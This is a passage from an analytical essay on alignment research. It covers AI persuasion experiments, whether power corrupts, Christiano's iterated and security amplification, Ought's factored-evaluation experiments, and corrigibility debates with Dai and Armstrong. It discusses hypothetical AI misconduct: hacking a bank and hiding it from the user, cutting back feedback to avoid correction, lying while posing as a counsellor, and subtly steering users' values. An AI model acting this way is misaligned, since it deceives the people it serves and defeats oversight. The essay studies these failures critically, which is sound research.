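Covert persuasion has been even less effective. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, the second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

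A likely reason is that people rarely talk to chatbots about economic policy. The result is reassuring about attempts to slip a particular opinion into everyday chatbot use, but less so about influences that could be present in almost every conversation, such as how much a chatbot encourages people to rely on it or to distrust their friends.

Outside experiments, there is little sign of AI persuasion on the scale that the laboratory results suggest. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had superhuman persuaders, we should see the effects, but there is no evidence of any. Linch puts current systems between an average person and an average professional, if persuasion includes skills such as building relationships and getting attention. But Linch also describes a covert test by Zurich researchers on a Reddit forum where people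 invite others to change their views. The researchers' AI accounts did better than about 98% of real users, and lied freely, in one case by posing as a trauma counsellor.

### Why a changed mind is not yet a corrupted one

In the last of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

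Linch objects that how people give away fractions of a pound may be a poor guide to real donations. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) gives this some support, from an experiment with more at stake. It recruited 150 people as advisers and 450 to decide how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. Neither an AI's advice nor another person's changed how much the deciders gave. But the AI was an adviser, not a fundraiser, so it may not have been pushing in any particular direction.

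Even the large effects are not evidence of corrupted values. Someone who gives Save the Children another 21 pence after learning how it spends the money may have the same values as before, and someone who gives up a conspiracy theory has probably improved by their own standards.

To demonstrate corruption, an experimenter would need to find a lasting change in what people care about and show that they would have rejected it if they had reflected well beforehand. Researchers could do part of this by asking people in advance which kinds of influence they would accept, then testing them again months later, after they had heard the best case for the other side. Researchers would still have to decide what counts as reflecting well, which no experiment can settle.

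People's opinions and actions can also diverge, so inferring values from either is risky. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that effects on attitudes and on behaviour could be uncorrelated in earlier work.

### Trained supervisors as gatekeepers

If ordinary users are easy to corrupt, more careful people could be put in charge, such as the trained supervisors Shah hoped for. Dai asked him how anyone could train a person to resist deliberate manipulation. Shah said good reasoning habits would help somewhat, but he had mostly been thinking of other situations.

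Dai then asked whether this meant that a small group of highly trained supervisors would act as gatekeepers to all AIs and, for example, refuse requests for technologies people weren't ready for. Shah said it basically did. He imagined that each AI would have its own supervisors and learn from their patterns of reasoning. It would consider for itself whether people were ready for a technology, instead of just handing it over.

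Dai pointed out that the supervisors and their AIs would presumably also have to stop everyone else from running an AI without the same training. He thought this position carried a high risk of corruption, and that training that reliably prevented it would be hard to find. Shah replied that they probably would have to, though he hadn't thought about it much. He agreed that the risk could be a problem but wasn't sure it was a deal-breaker.

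The plan would protect everybody's values by giving a few people enormous power over everybody else. Whether it is worthwhile depends partly on how that power affects the people who hold it.

### Whether power changes moral judgement

Much of the best-known evidence is poor. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked people to recall either having power over someone or being in someone else's power, and then to draw a letter E on their own forehead. Of those who recalled having power, 33% drew the E so that it read correctly to themselves rather than to an onlooker, compared with 12% of the others. This suggested that power makes people worse at seeing things from another point of view. But Many Labs 3, a 2016 project that repeated ten psychological findings with students from 20 universities and an online sample, found practically no effect using a different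 perspective-taking test from the same paper.

A 2010 experiment with 42 participants reported that "power poses" make people bolder and change their hormones. Eva Ranehill and colleagues tested this with 200 participants in 2015 and found that the poses made people feel slightly more powerful but had no effect on their hormones or willingness to take risks.

Later work has also cast doubt on the Stanford prison experiment. In 1971, Philip Zimbardo assigned students to play guards or prisoners, and the guards mistreated the prisoners, apparently because of the role alone. Thibault Le Texier's *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019) used the archives to show that the experimenters had told the guards a good deal about how to behave. When Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran a prison study with the BBC, the guards were reluctant to use their authority and the prisoners overthrew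 them.

Experiments with real money are more informative. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let some participants decide how to pay themselves and their followers. These leaders could earn more by choosing options that reduced the group's total. In an experiment with 478 people, leaders abused their position more when they had more followers or more options to choose from. In another with 240 people, the more honest leaders behaved better at first, but having power still made their behavior worse over time.

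This is the closest of these experiments to Dai's fear, though it measured leaders' behavior rather than their views of what was right. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues found a more hopeful pattern in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012). When people felt powerful, those with a weak moral identity (being moral mattered less to how they saw themselves) acted more selfishly, while those with a strong one acted less selfishly. If that is right, power partly brings out values people already have, so choosing the gatekeepers carefully would help.

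Studies of real politics involve higher stakes but control less well for other causes. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011), Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found from audits of Brazilian local governments that mayors who could stand for re-election misappropriated 27% less money than mayors who couldn't. The likely explanation is that voters lose their hold over a mayor who can't run again, rather than that a term limit changes the mayor's conscience, and voters would have no hold over Dai's gatekeepers.

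Individual rulers are harder to interpret. In May 1791, Maximilien Robespierre urged the French assembly to abolish the death penalty. By December 1792 he was demanding the king's execution, while insisting that he still hated the death penalty in general, and by 1794 he was defending the Terror. Power may have corrupted his values. He would have said that his values hadn't changed and that war and treason had left him no choice. We can't settle this because we don't know what he would have done with less power. There are also counterexamples, such as George Washington, who gave up command of a victorious army in 1783 and the presidency in 1797.

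Together, these studies provide decent evidence that people with unaccountable power behave more selfishly on average, but much less evidence about whether power changes what they sincerely believe is right. Either effect would be bad in someone who controlled access to every AI in the world, which is far more power than anyone in these studies had.

### Answering small questions and directing the system

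Christiano pointed out that humans have two roles in iterated amplification, overseer and user, and that Shah's trained supervisors could fill only the first. They can't take the users' place because the finished AI is supposed to help its users get what they really want.

The three dangers affect these roles very unequally. An overseer who answers a small question about bond yields gains nothing from answering one way or the other, so the experiments on power have little bearing on that person. Persuasion is a more realistic danger, because the overseer reads replies from a model, any of which might contain a wrong but convincing argument. If a few dozen overseers shape a system that millions of people use, they have considerable influence as a group, but each of them sees very little of it.

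The user faces new situations, persuasion and power at once. They may talk to the system every day, acquire abilities that nobody had a year earlier, and gain an advantage over people with worse assistants.

Christiano usually imagined the overseer as someone like a Google engineer and the user as someone like a visitor to Google's website. He expected the product to serve its users imperfectly because the engineers' motives were imperfect, as happens with other technologies. Dai observed that such an AI presumably wouldn't tell a user how to hack into a bank or reveal its own source code, so it would help people only within limits the company chose.

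The managers who choose those limits can tell the overseers what to reward, and their decisions apply to everyone who uses the product. They are neither overseers in Christiano's sense nor ordinary users. Hackenburg and colleagues describe a similar concern that the companies controlling the most persuasive systems could tilt public arguments by deciding which positions their models will argue for. The companies would still have that influence even if every user had equal access. The research on power is therefore more relevant to these managers than to the people who answer the small questions.

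## Why protecting the overseer may cost the overseer's knowledge

Christiano wanted to protect overseers from corrupting arguments by limiting everything they read to pieces too small to contain one. Dai thought this would also exclude much of the knowledge that makes a human overseer worth having.

### Security amplification

Reliability amplification can't help against an argument that works on every copy of the overseer. Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* addresses that case, defining an attack as a sequence of messages that makes someone stop cooperating with the person they are talking to. Security amplification combines many people into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them.

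Suppose we can measure how complex a question is. Let kA be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and k0 the complexity of basic questions, which are too simple to split any further. Christiano hopes that

k0 < kA

If so, the group can split any message as complex as kA into pieces simpler than kA, so no member reads an attack. The simplest attack on the group is then more complex than the simplest attack on a person. A group whose members are groups would be even harder to attack, and after enough levels of nesting, nobody could find an attack.

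This requires a way to work on a message that nobody reads in full. Christiano calls his procedure meta-execution, and in it people ask about parts of the message and hand those parts on to others. It also requires a definition of complexity. Christiano imagined someone asking him for random questions, which he would pick by any method that isn't actively evil. If a question Q comes up with probability µ(Q), its complexity in bits is

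k(Q) = −log₂ µ(Q)

A question that comes up once in a thousand tries has a complexity of about 10 bits, and one that comes up once in 100 million tries has about 27.

Half of the time, his method is to think of a random question and then pick one of the sub-questions that would arise in answering it. So a sub-question that belongs to many larger questions comes up often and counts as simple. For instance, you might need the date of an event to work out whether it helped cause the Great Depression, or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. If each larger question Qi has N sub-questions, then for a sub-question Q′

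µ(Q′) > Σµ(Qi) / 2N

Say N is 16, and 1,000 equally likely questions all lead to Q′. Then Q′ is at least 1,000/32, or about 31, times as probable as any of them, which makes it about 5 bits simpler. If fewer than 32 questions lead to it, the formula doesn't guarantee that it is simpler at all. In other words, a safe sub-question must not reveal where it came from. A sub-question with a whole manipulative speech pasted into it fails this test, since it could hardly have come from anywhere else. (Christiano was sure that this wasn't the right definition and hoped somebody would find a better one.)

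He also estimated how simple the questions need to be. A person who writes one question every 30 seconds produces about 200,000 in a working year, so ten people produce 2 million. He suspected that a little deliberate searching would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random choice, which would make it feasible to test the equivalent of 100 million (10⁸) random questions. He would be surprised if that turned up an attack on a careful, well-briefed overseer. He felt pretty safe assuming that 10⁸ questions would contain no attacks and pretty unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰, and he didn't know where in between the attacks would start.

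The test works for attacks that the testers can recognise. Everyone will notice if an overseer starts insulting people. But if a short argument leads the overseer to a false conclusion about ethics, the testers may find the argument convincing too and record the question as harmless.

### A translator who never sees the sentence

Some skills are lost when a task is split into small parts. Christiano discusses a case that Dai suggested. Someone who has learned a language from thousands of examples can often translate a sentence without being able to explain how. They can use what they know only by reading the sentence.

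Suppose three translators each get one part of the French sentence "Il a posé un lapin à son avocat". The first translates "il a posé" as "he put", and the second correctly translates "un lapin" as "a rabbit". The third gets "à son avocat", where "avocat" can mean either "lawyer" or "avocado". Because the sentence seems to be about putting a rabbit somewhere, the third translator guesses "on his avocado". The sentence actually means that he stood his lawyer up. A fluent reader sees this immediately, because "poser un lapin à quelqu'un" is an idiom for failing to turn up to meet someone.

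A good dictionary lists the idiom, so the group could still recover the meaning. But somebody would have to suspect an idiom, and the person looking at the words "a rabbit" has no reason to.

Christiano proposed to keep splitting tasks anyway and accept the loss. After enough rounds, the system might know no French and only be able to suggest consulting a dictionary. He described this as replacing the original human with an "impoverished overseer" who can respond only to the billion most common queries. He cared more about whether this overseer would still be universal, meaning that enough copies working together could become arbitrarily smart. If they could, the system might later relearn French from books and people.

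### From translation to being helpful

Losing French would be a nuisance, but Dai argued in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, which appeared by early April 2018, that the same process could also remove the overseer's ability to understand a request and be helpful.

Suppose a user writes, "Find a flat near me that my mother can manage." "Manage" could refer to the stairs, the rent or the housework, and the user may not have asked his mother whether she wants to move. A friend would notice much of this without trying. If a group splits the request into questions about distance, lifts and prices, it may answer each one correctly and still recommend a flat when the mother has no intention of moving.

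A defender could add the sub-question "What might 'manage' mean here?" That works if someone notices that the word needs interpreting. Dai argued that people with a shallow grasp of a language often don't realise that a sentence is ambiguous, so the impoverished overseer would take things too literally without knowing it.

Dai then considered how he tries to be helpful himself. He builds a picture of the user from everything he knows about them and about people in general. He uses it to work out what the request means, then looks for a way to satisfy it that respects the user's values and, above all, keeps the user in control. He couldn't write down most of the information, methods and judgement this requires. As with French, he can use them only when he sees enough of the situation.

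With large inputs, the overseer can use everything they know, but one of those inputs might corrupt them. Small inputs are safer, but the AI then learns from someone who uses very little of their knowledge.

The first commenter under the post described this as a trade-off. An overseer who gets plenty of information could be generally competent but might work against the user. One who can answer only a restricted set of questions may never intend harm but won't be competent enough to be much use. The commenter was unsure whether an acceptable middle point existed.

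Splitting can also go wrong when every overseer understands their own piece. In Christiano's example, someone asks "What does the user want?", gets a description of the user's values, and then asks "What behavior is best according to those values?" Both questions seem harmless, but the description may be wrong, and a system that optimizes for it has no incentive to let the user change it. Christiano recommended asking what to do given that the description is only a best guess about the user's values.

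Dai had read the example differently, assuming the description would include uncertainty, and he guessed that more than 80% of readers were also confused by it. That is a bad sign for the scheme, because careful readers who had studied it for years missed a difference that overseers would need to get right in ten minutes. Christiano wrote that being sensible isn't enough here and overseers would need a better theory of which kinds of optimization cause problems.

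### Learning the missing knowledge from outside

Christiano proposed solving the translation problem by letting the finished system learn from its surroundings. The same approach might work for helpfulness. The system could read about how people talk and what they object to, ask them questions, and use what it learns to split tasks more sensibly.

Dai objected that the basic units of such a system contribute little except the ability to carry out literal instructions, so he couldn't see what the system gains over ordinary machine learning applied to the same material. He also objected that if the AI learns from people outside the system, it faces the same dilemma again. It could show them large inputs and risk corrupting them, or show them small ones and miss what they know but can't put into words.

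Christiano admitted in his original post that learning from outside doesn't remove the problem, but thought it might separate the problem from training the agent. In the comments, he said one reason to prefer amplification to ordinary learning is that humans supply the reasoning that makes the system's picture of the world a good one. They therefore understand how that reasoning works, even if the picture includes many regularities that nobody can explain.

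Dai's worry about outside people applies mainly to an AI that needs to show them dangerous material. A great deal of knowledge about being helpful is already in novels, letters and advice columns, and an AI can't corrupt the people who wrote them by reading their work. But to learn what this particular user's mother wants, the AI has to talk to someone.

Dai also thought that an AI would need superhuman speed or intelligence to work out what people are like from scratch. Until then, it would be either dangerous or not generally useful, so the approach wouldn't be ready when AI reached human level. Christiano disagreed if "dangerous" meant unacceptably dangerous, and pointed out that perfect safety would require, among other things, a perfect understanding of physics. Dai explained that he meant substantially more dangerous than a typical human assistant.

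### Training, tables and manuals

Another participant in the discussion suggested preparing the overseers. A person with 15 minutes might not find the ambiguity in a request, but a community of AI researchers with years to think could train that person and give them assistants so that together they would find it.

Dai replied that this seemed as hard as writing a program that models people and reliably detects its own errors. The overseers can't use their natural feel for other people on such small inputs, so they would follow instructions mechanically, as "human transistors". He asked why, in that case, a computer shouldn't run the instructions instead.

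Christiano saw two advantages in amplification even so. People can do more with a small input than any handwritten rule can. More importantly, researchers might find a method that works but is hopelessly slow, and amplification could make it fast enough to compete with other AI. Dai observed that this version doesn't need a human overseer at all, and Christiano more or less agreed. He estimated that if amplification worked well, there was about a 50% chance it would use an explicit "core" for reasoning that researchers understand. Otherwise it would use a messy one learned from humans.

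He had already described the simplest form of such a core. If the impoverished overseer is universal, researchers could record human answers to all the basic questions in a giant lookup table. A computer that consulted the table often enough could produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour.

A later post on the Alignment Forum argued that people's intuitions about whether HCH is safe depend on which human they imagine inside it. Some imagine Bob, a well-meaning person hired through an online marketplace, who sees one question, thinks briefly, and sends sub-questions to others like him. According to the post, Bob's good intentions are not enough reason to trust the whole system, because it might hand control to an unsafe process without his noticing.

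Others imagine a team of safety researchers, led by Alice, who write down 100 million possible questions. For each one, the team specifies the sub-questions to ask and the code to combine the answers. The "human" is then just this table. In the post's last version, Bob returns with a manual from Alice's team, because the full table would be too large to write. Similarly, nobody could list the German translation of every ten-word English sentence, but people can learn to translate any of them.

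At ten minutes per entry, 100 million entries would take about 9,000 working years, so a staff of 1,000 could finish in nine years. That would be expensive but plausible for a company that spends tens of billions on computers, though working out what to write would be much harder.

The manual and the table bring back the reliance on researchers that amplification seemed to remove. Daniel Dewey had praised Christiano's approach because it learns to reason in ways people endorse, instead of relying on researchers to find and formally solve every critical problem of reasoning beforehand. A commenter quoted this passage and asked whether we aren't back to relying on the researchers if Bob only applies the manual. The post's author agreed "to some extent". Someone else thought that both versions sounded a lot like old-fashioned AI, in which programmers wrote the rules by hand.

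The author argued in defence that a huge table leaves room for redundancy. Alice's team could add copies of every question with common typing errors, and a thousand checks that flag when something has gone wrong. Bob can also correct errors himself, but only the few kinds that are visible in a small input.

The manual has an advantage over an unprepared Bob because the people writing it can take years, argue with outsiders and revise it, while Bob has to answer now. But their philosophical mistakes would affect every answer the system gives, so the system would depend on their competence instead of the overseers'. Christiano seems to have accepted much of this. He thought that if MIRI's kind of research proved valuable, it would most likely be by finding an explicit core. He expected this core to be more like a solution to metaphilosophy, a way of automating the process by which humans answer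 questions such as which theory of decision-making is right, than an answer to such a question.

### The AI that hacks a bank

Dai gave an example of what could go wrong if the AI doesn't know enough about its user. He asks it to make some money, and it hacks into his bank undetected, because it doesn't know that this is against his morals.

Dai regarded this as a failure of corrigibility, but Christiano considered it a mistake that a competent system would avoid, though he thought no system could avoid all such mistakes. The hack would be incorrigible if the AI had kept it secret because it knew that Dai would otherwise correct it, or if it had cut back the usual ways of asking for feedback. Christiano thought designers had a much better chance of ruling out such behaviour, because the AI would have to do something actively wrong rather than just fail to know something.

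| What the AI does | Why | Christiano's classification |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks the bank undetected | It doesn't know that the user would object | Mistake |
| Hacks the bank undetected | It knows that the user would stop a hack they could see | Incorrigible |
| Stops asking the user for feedback | The user might interfere | Incorrigible |

The commenter who had described the trade-off drew the line between failures of intent and failures of competence differently. This commenter counted the hack as a failure of intent because the AI had formed a rough model of the user's morals and relied on it too heavily, without asking a question or noticing that it could follow a more ordinary plan. A pure failure of competence would be an AI underestimating the police when its user doesn't mind bank robbery but does mind prison.

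Christiano's distinction helps in deciding what to fix, because an AI that makes mistakes needs better knowledge, while one that hides things from its user needs different training. But an AI that hides a hack from the bank's security staff may hide it from the user too, without intending to avoid correction. Christiano's basin of attraction depends on people being able to notice and correct errors. He thought a mistake of this size was not nearly severe enough to push the system out of the basin. That is plausible for one hack that shows up in next month's bank statement, but less so for a mistake nobody discovers for ten years.

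Zhu raised the related problem that an AI that checks important decisions with its user has to know which decisions the user would find important. He thought this would require it to share many of the user's concepts. Christiano disagreed that this was a matter of corrigibility. If you make a disastrous moral choice without recognising it as one, you have destroyed something valuable, but you haven't resisted anyone's attempt to correct you.

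Later in the discussion, Dai wrote that he seemed to have seriously misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility. He had concluded from Christiano's 2017 post that a corrigible AI must be nearly as good as a human at modelling its user. Christiano explained that he had meant an AI that helps people as well as it can, however limited its abilities. He accepted that his post had been unclear and said he still had no simple definition. Dai added a note to the top of his own post.

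Christiano considered Dai's post a reasonable response to what Christiano had published, and a "reasonable but not decisive objection" to his best guess at the time about how amplification could work.

The correction removes part of Dai's conclusion, because under Christiano's definition an overseer with little knowledge can still be corrigible. Restricting the overseer to small inputs therefore need not destroy corrigibility, but it may still leave the system bad at understanding people. Christiano granted that a small core of reasoning could not reliably detect ambiguities, but he hoped that a core could be safe from the beginning and become competent as amplification went on. Dai still wondered how much a system built from overseers who know little could safely learn about helping people, and whether it would be good enough to attract users and protect them against competing AIs that mean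 harm.

### Ought's relay

Dai and Christiano both wanted evidence. Dai sent a link to his post to Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought, a research group that used human volunteers to test factored cognition, the idea that people can solve hard problems in small pieces. Christiano hoped for experiments that would clearly show how complex tasks divide into smaller ones and where dividing them might introduce bad optimization. But Dai doubted that Ought could settle his main question, which he thought would take a great deal of amplification.

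A progress report by Ought (2018) describes Relay, an exploratory project that Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans later wrote up in *Solving math problems by relay*. Between September and November 2018, 103 programmers worked on mathematical puzzles such as counting the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each person had ten minutes, then passed the notes and unfinished code to someone new.

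One programmer working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes for a problem. The volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem started, though some chains were very short and one had 41 people.

The 41-person chain failed partly because of one wrong line of code that nobody fixed. A former player explained in the comments that you often need to understand both the problem and the program to find a bug, and some players spent their entire ten minutes reading. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. This fits Dai's argument fairly well, since noticing that something is wrong with the whole often requires context that writing a prime test does not.

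Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in a relay. Most volunteers tried only a few problems and had little chance to develop good habits. The relay limited people's time but not how much they could read (one document ran to ten pages), so it didn't test the small inputs that Christiano wanted for security.

### Judging an answer without reading the text

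In March 2019, Ought began splitting up the work of checking answers rather than the work of producing them. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that splitting up any interesting task required enormous trees of work, and that checking an answer is often easier than producing one.

In the new experiments, a judge had to decide which of two answers about a music review was honest. The judge could read at most 650 characters and never saw the full review. Two experts had read it, one honest and one trying to trick the judge, but neither could lie about quotations. The judge could ask them up to six questions, and for each question another judge chose between the experts' answers in the same way.

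Ought reported that it hadn't yet shown that this works reliably. Players tended to find tricks that worked for little besides music reviews. The trees still grew too large, and in an extreme case 22 people completed 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching an answer.

Even 650 characters is a lot by Christiano's standard. It comes to about 100 words. If a writer had a choice of only two options for each word, there would be

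2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰

possible messages, which is already past the number that made him feel pretty unsafe. About 27 words chosen in this way would use up the 10⁸ he felt pretty safe with. So the judges struggled with much larger pieces than the ones he trusted.

The most detailed results come from Ought (2020), an experiment with reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with an argument, and another expert added quotations against it. In the longer version, quotations supported several smaller claims, which supported the main one. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The group accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

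| Material for the judges | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true | Correct verdicts overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 8% | 100% | 55% |
| Claim and quotations | 36% | 82% | 65% |
| Claim, smaller claims and quotations | 42% | 91% | 69% |

So judges who never saw the review could still catch some bad arguments. But about half of the 49 claims were false, so rejecting all of them would have given 51% correct verdicts. Ought also chose the thresholds for each row after seeing the data. With two other reasonable settings, accuracy in the last row falls to 59% and 55%. The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and the results don't establish that longer arguments worked better than shorter ones.

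The mistakes are more informative than the totals. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The expert defending it quoted the reviewer calling them "rich kids" and "brats", and judges took this to mean teenagers. The reviewer meant immature adults, one of whom had graduated from college. The opposing expert couldn't show this in a 200-character quotation because the evidence was spread over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters. Judges also had trouble with irony and with reviews that convey praise through the tone of a whole paragraph.

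This is close to the failure Dai predicted, where someone who sees a small piece misreads it without realizing it could be misread. But the rules of the experiment contributed to it. The opposing expert could only quote the review, and couldn't state that one of the characters had finished college and let another judge check it. Ought proposed allowing such statements, along with larger trees. That might well have prevented this error, but it depends on an expert who has read the whole review, and under security amplification nobody reads all of a dangerous text.

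None of these experiments tested whether reading less protects a judge's values or willingness to cooperate, which is the benefit small inputs are supposed to bring. The deceitful experts tried only to make judges choose wrong answers. To test both sides of the dilemma, researchers could give some people a whole request and others only fragments, then have a persuader try to turn both groups against the user. They could compare how well each group understood the request and how often each gave in.

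Ought planned to continue with deeper trees and longer texts. Dai later asked in a comment on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) whether this had been the last update. The results didn't seem very conclusive to him, and he wanted to know what had happened and what it implied for schemes of this type. Another forum participant thought failure would have meant little anyway, because Ought chose tasks where success would help build a case for safety, not tasks so easy that failure would rule the idea out.

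*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) examines a related problem, whether a chain of supervisors can work when each one is weaker than the system it supervises. It calculates the odds of success for nested oversight, in which a trusted system checks a somewhat stronger one, which then helps to check a still stronger one. In its numerical examples, the chance of success is below 52% when the final system is 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer, and it falls further as the gap grows. (In Elo, the chess rating system, a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%.) Amplification also relies on each model to help train its successor, but it keeps a human in every round and is meant to take small steps, so its odds could be better or worse than these.

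## Whether amplification solves these problems or leaves them to people

Suppose the technical parts of iterated amplification all work. The overseers keep their good judgement, distillation copies it faithfully, and the finished AI sincerely tries to help its user. The user may still be wrong about ethics, or about what they want from life, and an AI that faithfully helps them will help them act on the mistake. This is the deferral objection, which runs as follows:

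1. A corrigible AI leaves decisions about what to aim for to the people it serves.
2. Those people are wrong about some philosophical questions and can't tell which.
3. The AI makes them much better at acting on their answers, including the wrong ones.
4. So a philosophical error that used to do limited damage may do enormous or permanent damage, even though the AI never disobeyed or deceived anyone.

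The objection accepts that the AI is aligned in Christiano's sense. One later commenter compared the situation to a set of matryoshka dolls, in which corrigibility moves the alignment problem outwards by one doll, from the AI to whoever controls it.

### A core that does not know its own values

Dai raised an early version of this problem in a forum discussion of Christiano's approach. He pointed out that the scheme has to build an efficient, aligned system out of a human whose judgement everything else copies, but who doesn't know what their values are and has no explicit method for finding out. It would be even worse if the human thought they knew their values and were wrong. Dai thought Christiano recognised this difficulty but many other people didn't.

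Dai worried that some researchers believed, or were letting policymakers believe, that people have definite values and fall short of them in predictable ways. If a man wants to be at work by nine but always underestimates the traffic, an AI could work out his goal by allowing for his error. But a man who can't decide whether he owes more to his children or to starving strangers may not have a settled goal for the AI to find. Dai accepted that if everyone were like the first man, learning values from behaviour might be enough, once researchers had solved some other technical problems.

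The reply was that people should treat metaphilosophy and the control of AI as separate problems. This contradicted earlier writers, who had argued that humanity must settle a wide range of philosophical questions before building AI because the builders would have to lock in the answers. The reply included the concession that particular errors could do serious harm, such as a mistake about how to weigh haste against the risk of extinction.

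Dai said he didn't mean to discourage anyone who already knew about the problem. The reply addresses the fear that builders will build bad philosophy permanently into a machine, but people can also make bad philosophy permanent themselves, years later, with the machine's help.

### Showing an AI how to reason and telling it what to want

Christiano distinguishes between overseers and users. Overseers provide examples of helpful reasoning, and they are needed only because nobody understands such reasoning well enough to write it down. Research like MIRI's could make them unnecessary. Users are the source of the AI's intended goals, so no theory of reasoning can replace them.

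| | Overseer | User |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI gets from them | How to reason helpfully | What to help with |
| Effect of a bad judgement | The AI learns a bad way of reasoning | A good AI works towards a bad end |
| Possible replacement | Someone better trained, or an explicit theory | None |
| Christiano's remedies | Training, and methods that tolerate the remaining flaws | Research on deliberation, AIs that help people clarify what they want, better institutions, more influence for wise people |

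One remedy for users is research on how to deliberate well and on what corrupts people's values, which would help both people and AIs. Christiano expected AIs to do most of this research eventually, but thought a lot of damage could happen first. Developers could also make AIs better at helping people find out what they want. The designers of potentially manipulative products choose the default settings, and those settings could make a huge difference to people who have no strong views about how their own preferences should change. Wise people could also gain influence by earning trust or acquiring resources.

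None of these remedies is part of amplification. Christiano said that intent alignment requires solving the overseers' safety problems, but that the users' problems are a separate matter. By his account, then, amplification leaves users' philosophical errors to people, with whatever help a well-meaning AI can give them.

Having two humans also complicates the basin of attraction. Dai noticed that the argument in *Corrigibility* involves only one, who trains the AI, receives its help and supplies the preferences. The AI improves because that person wants it to understand them better. Christiano explained that he usually imagined overseers training a general question-answering system, which would answer questions such as what an agent should do next to be corrigible to a customer called Alice. He said this leads to corrigibility towards Alice only if the overseers have appropriate motives.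 Their corrections will improve the AI's picture of what Alice values if they want it to understand that, but if the company mainly wants her to keep paying for her subscription, the AI will instead get better at predicting what keeps her paying.

### The valet and the billionaire

Even a single user can want different things at different times. Stuart Armstrong, who had already published a critique of amplification, discusses this in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018). In his example, a valet serves an ageing billionaire who is deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire asks for the family photo albums but won't have time to look through them all, so the valet could change the will by putting a few good pictures of one grandnephew on top. A better valet would bring a representative selection, or ask what criteria the billionaire wants to use and choose photos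 relevant to them.

Suppose he says he cares only about whether his grandnephews were kind and considerate, but you know that he also values flattery and would admit it if gently coaxed. Armstrong asks whether you should coax him, and whether you should select photos for flattery even if he never admits it. Perhaps only a very manipulative conversation would get him to admit it, even though it is true.

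In another version, the billionaire is going senile. He partly knows this and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but he is in denial about how much he has declined and has a seriously flawed picture of his younger self. You could try to keep the present man in control, or the man he used to be, or the man he wrongly remembers being. If you serve the present man, he may give his money to whoever visited last week. To serve the past man, you would have to overrule your employer based on your own reconstruction of who he was, which nobody can check. He might be happiest if you followed his mistaken picture of himself.

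In the hardest version, the billionaire has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, and he wants you to educate him and then help him choose one. You could emphasise administrative costs, appeal to his emotions or get him interested in animals. Each of these approaches fits his present values and would leave him with somewhat different ones.

Armstrong argued that there is little point in forbidding an AI to lie or make threats if it can bring people to the same beliefs and values through an hour of pleasant conversation. We would have to judge such an AI by comparing what people end up believing and valuing with what they should have ended up with. That requires working out human values, or at least a range of acceptable ones. An AI that had done this could simply pursue those values, so he thought corrigibility would add little, though weaker forms could be useful as training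 wheels.

*Corrigibility* gives a reason to doubt the last step. If an AI pursues someone's long-term values and accepts correction only as a means to that end, a slight difference between its values and theirs can make them adversaries. An AI that is sure it knows what the person would want at their best has a reason to stop them from acting on what they want now.

Christiano replied to Armstrong that we can also ask what an AI is trying to do. If his AI told him it was trying to get him to believe something, he would say it had misunderstood what he wanted, and it would change its behaviour. The AI could lie about its aim, but he would ask related questions and probably notice inconsistencies unless it told an elaborate set of consistent lies. He hoped that a series of such tests could separate AIs that behave corrigibly from AIs that work to undermine their users' understanding, with no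 ambiguous cases in between.

Armstrong thought this was a better version of corrigibility than he had seen, but said it's trivial to mislead people with truthful answers. A scheming valet could truthfully say he was doing his best to help the billionaire write his will. Armstrong also didn't see how the test would help with the charity lesson.

Another commenter thought the AI's motives mattered even there. It could acceptably steer the billionaire towards administrative costs because it had noticed that he was very frugal, but not because costs were easier for it to evaluate. Ideally, the commenter thought, it would describe all the ways he might be convinced and ask which he would endorse. This is sensible advice, but the AI has to describe them in some order, and order alone shifted professional philosophers' judgements about trolley cases.

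### A target the AI can move

Dai came up with a case that a test of motives would miss. An AI tells Christiano that he doesn't currently value X, but that according to its best understanding of moral philosophy he probably should, and that this will soon matter. It offers to schedule a time to go through the main arguments for and against. The AI is completely honest, but its understanding of moral philosophy is biased because it gives too much weight to certain types of argument, and its efforts to make the arguments easy to follow also make them very convincing. Christiano could get honest answers to many questions and still be convinced of a wrong X.

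Dai then asked which user the AI should be corrigible to. If it is the original user, with the values they had at the start, he saw no basin of attraction, because nothing pushes the AI back towards those values once it has talked the user out of them. If it is the current user, there may be a basin, but the AI can move it by changing the user's values.

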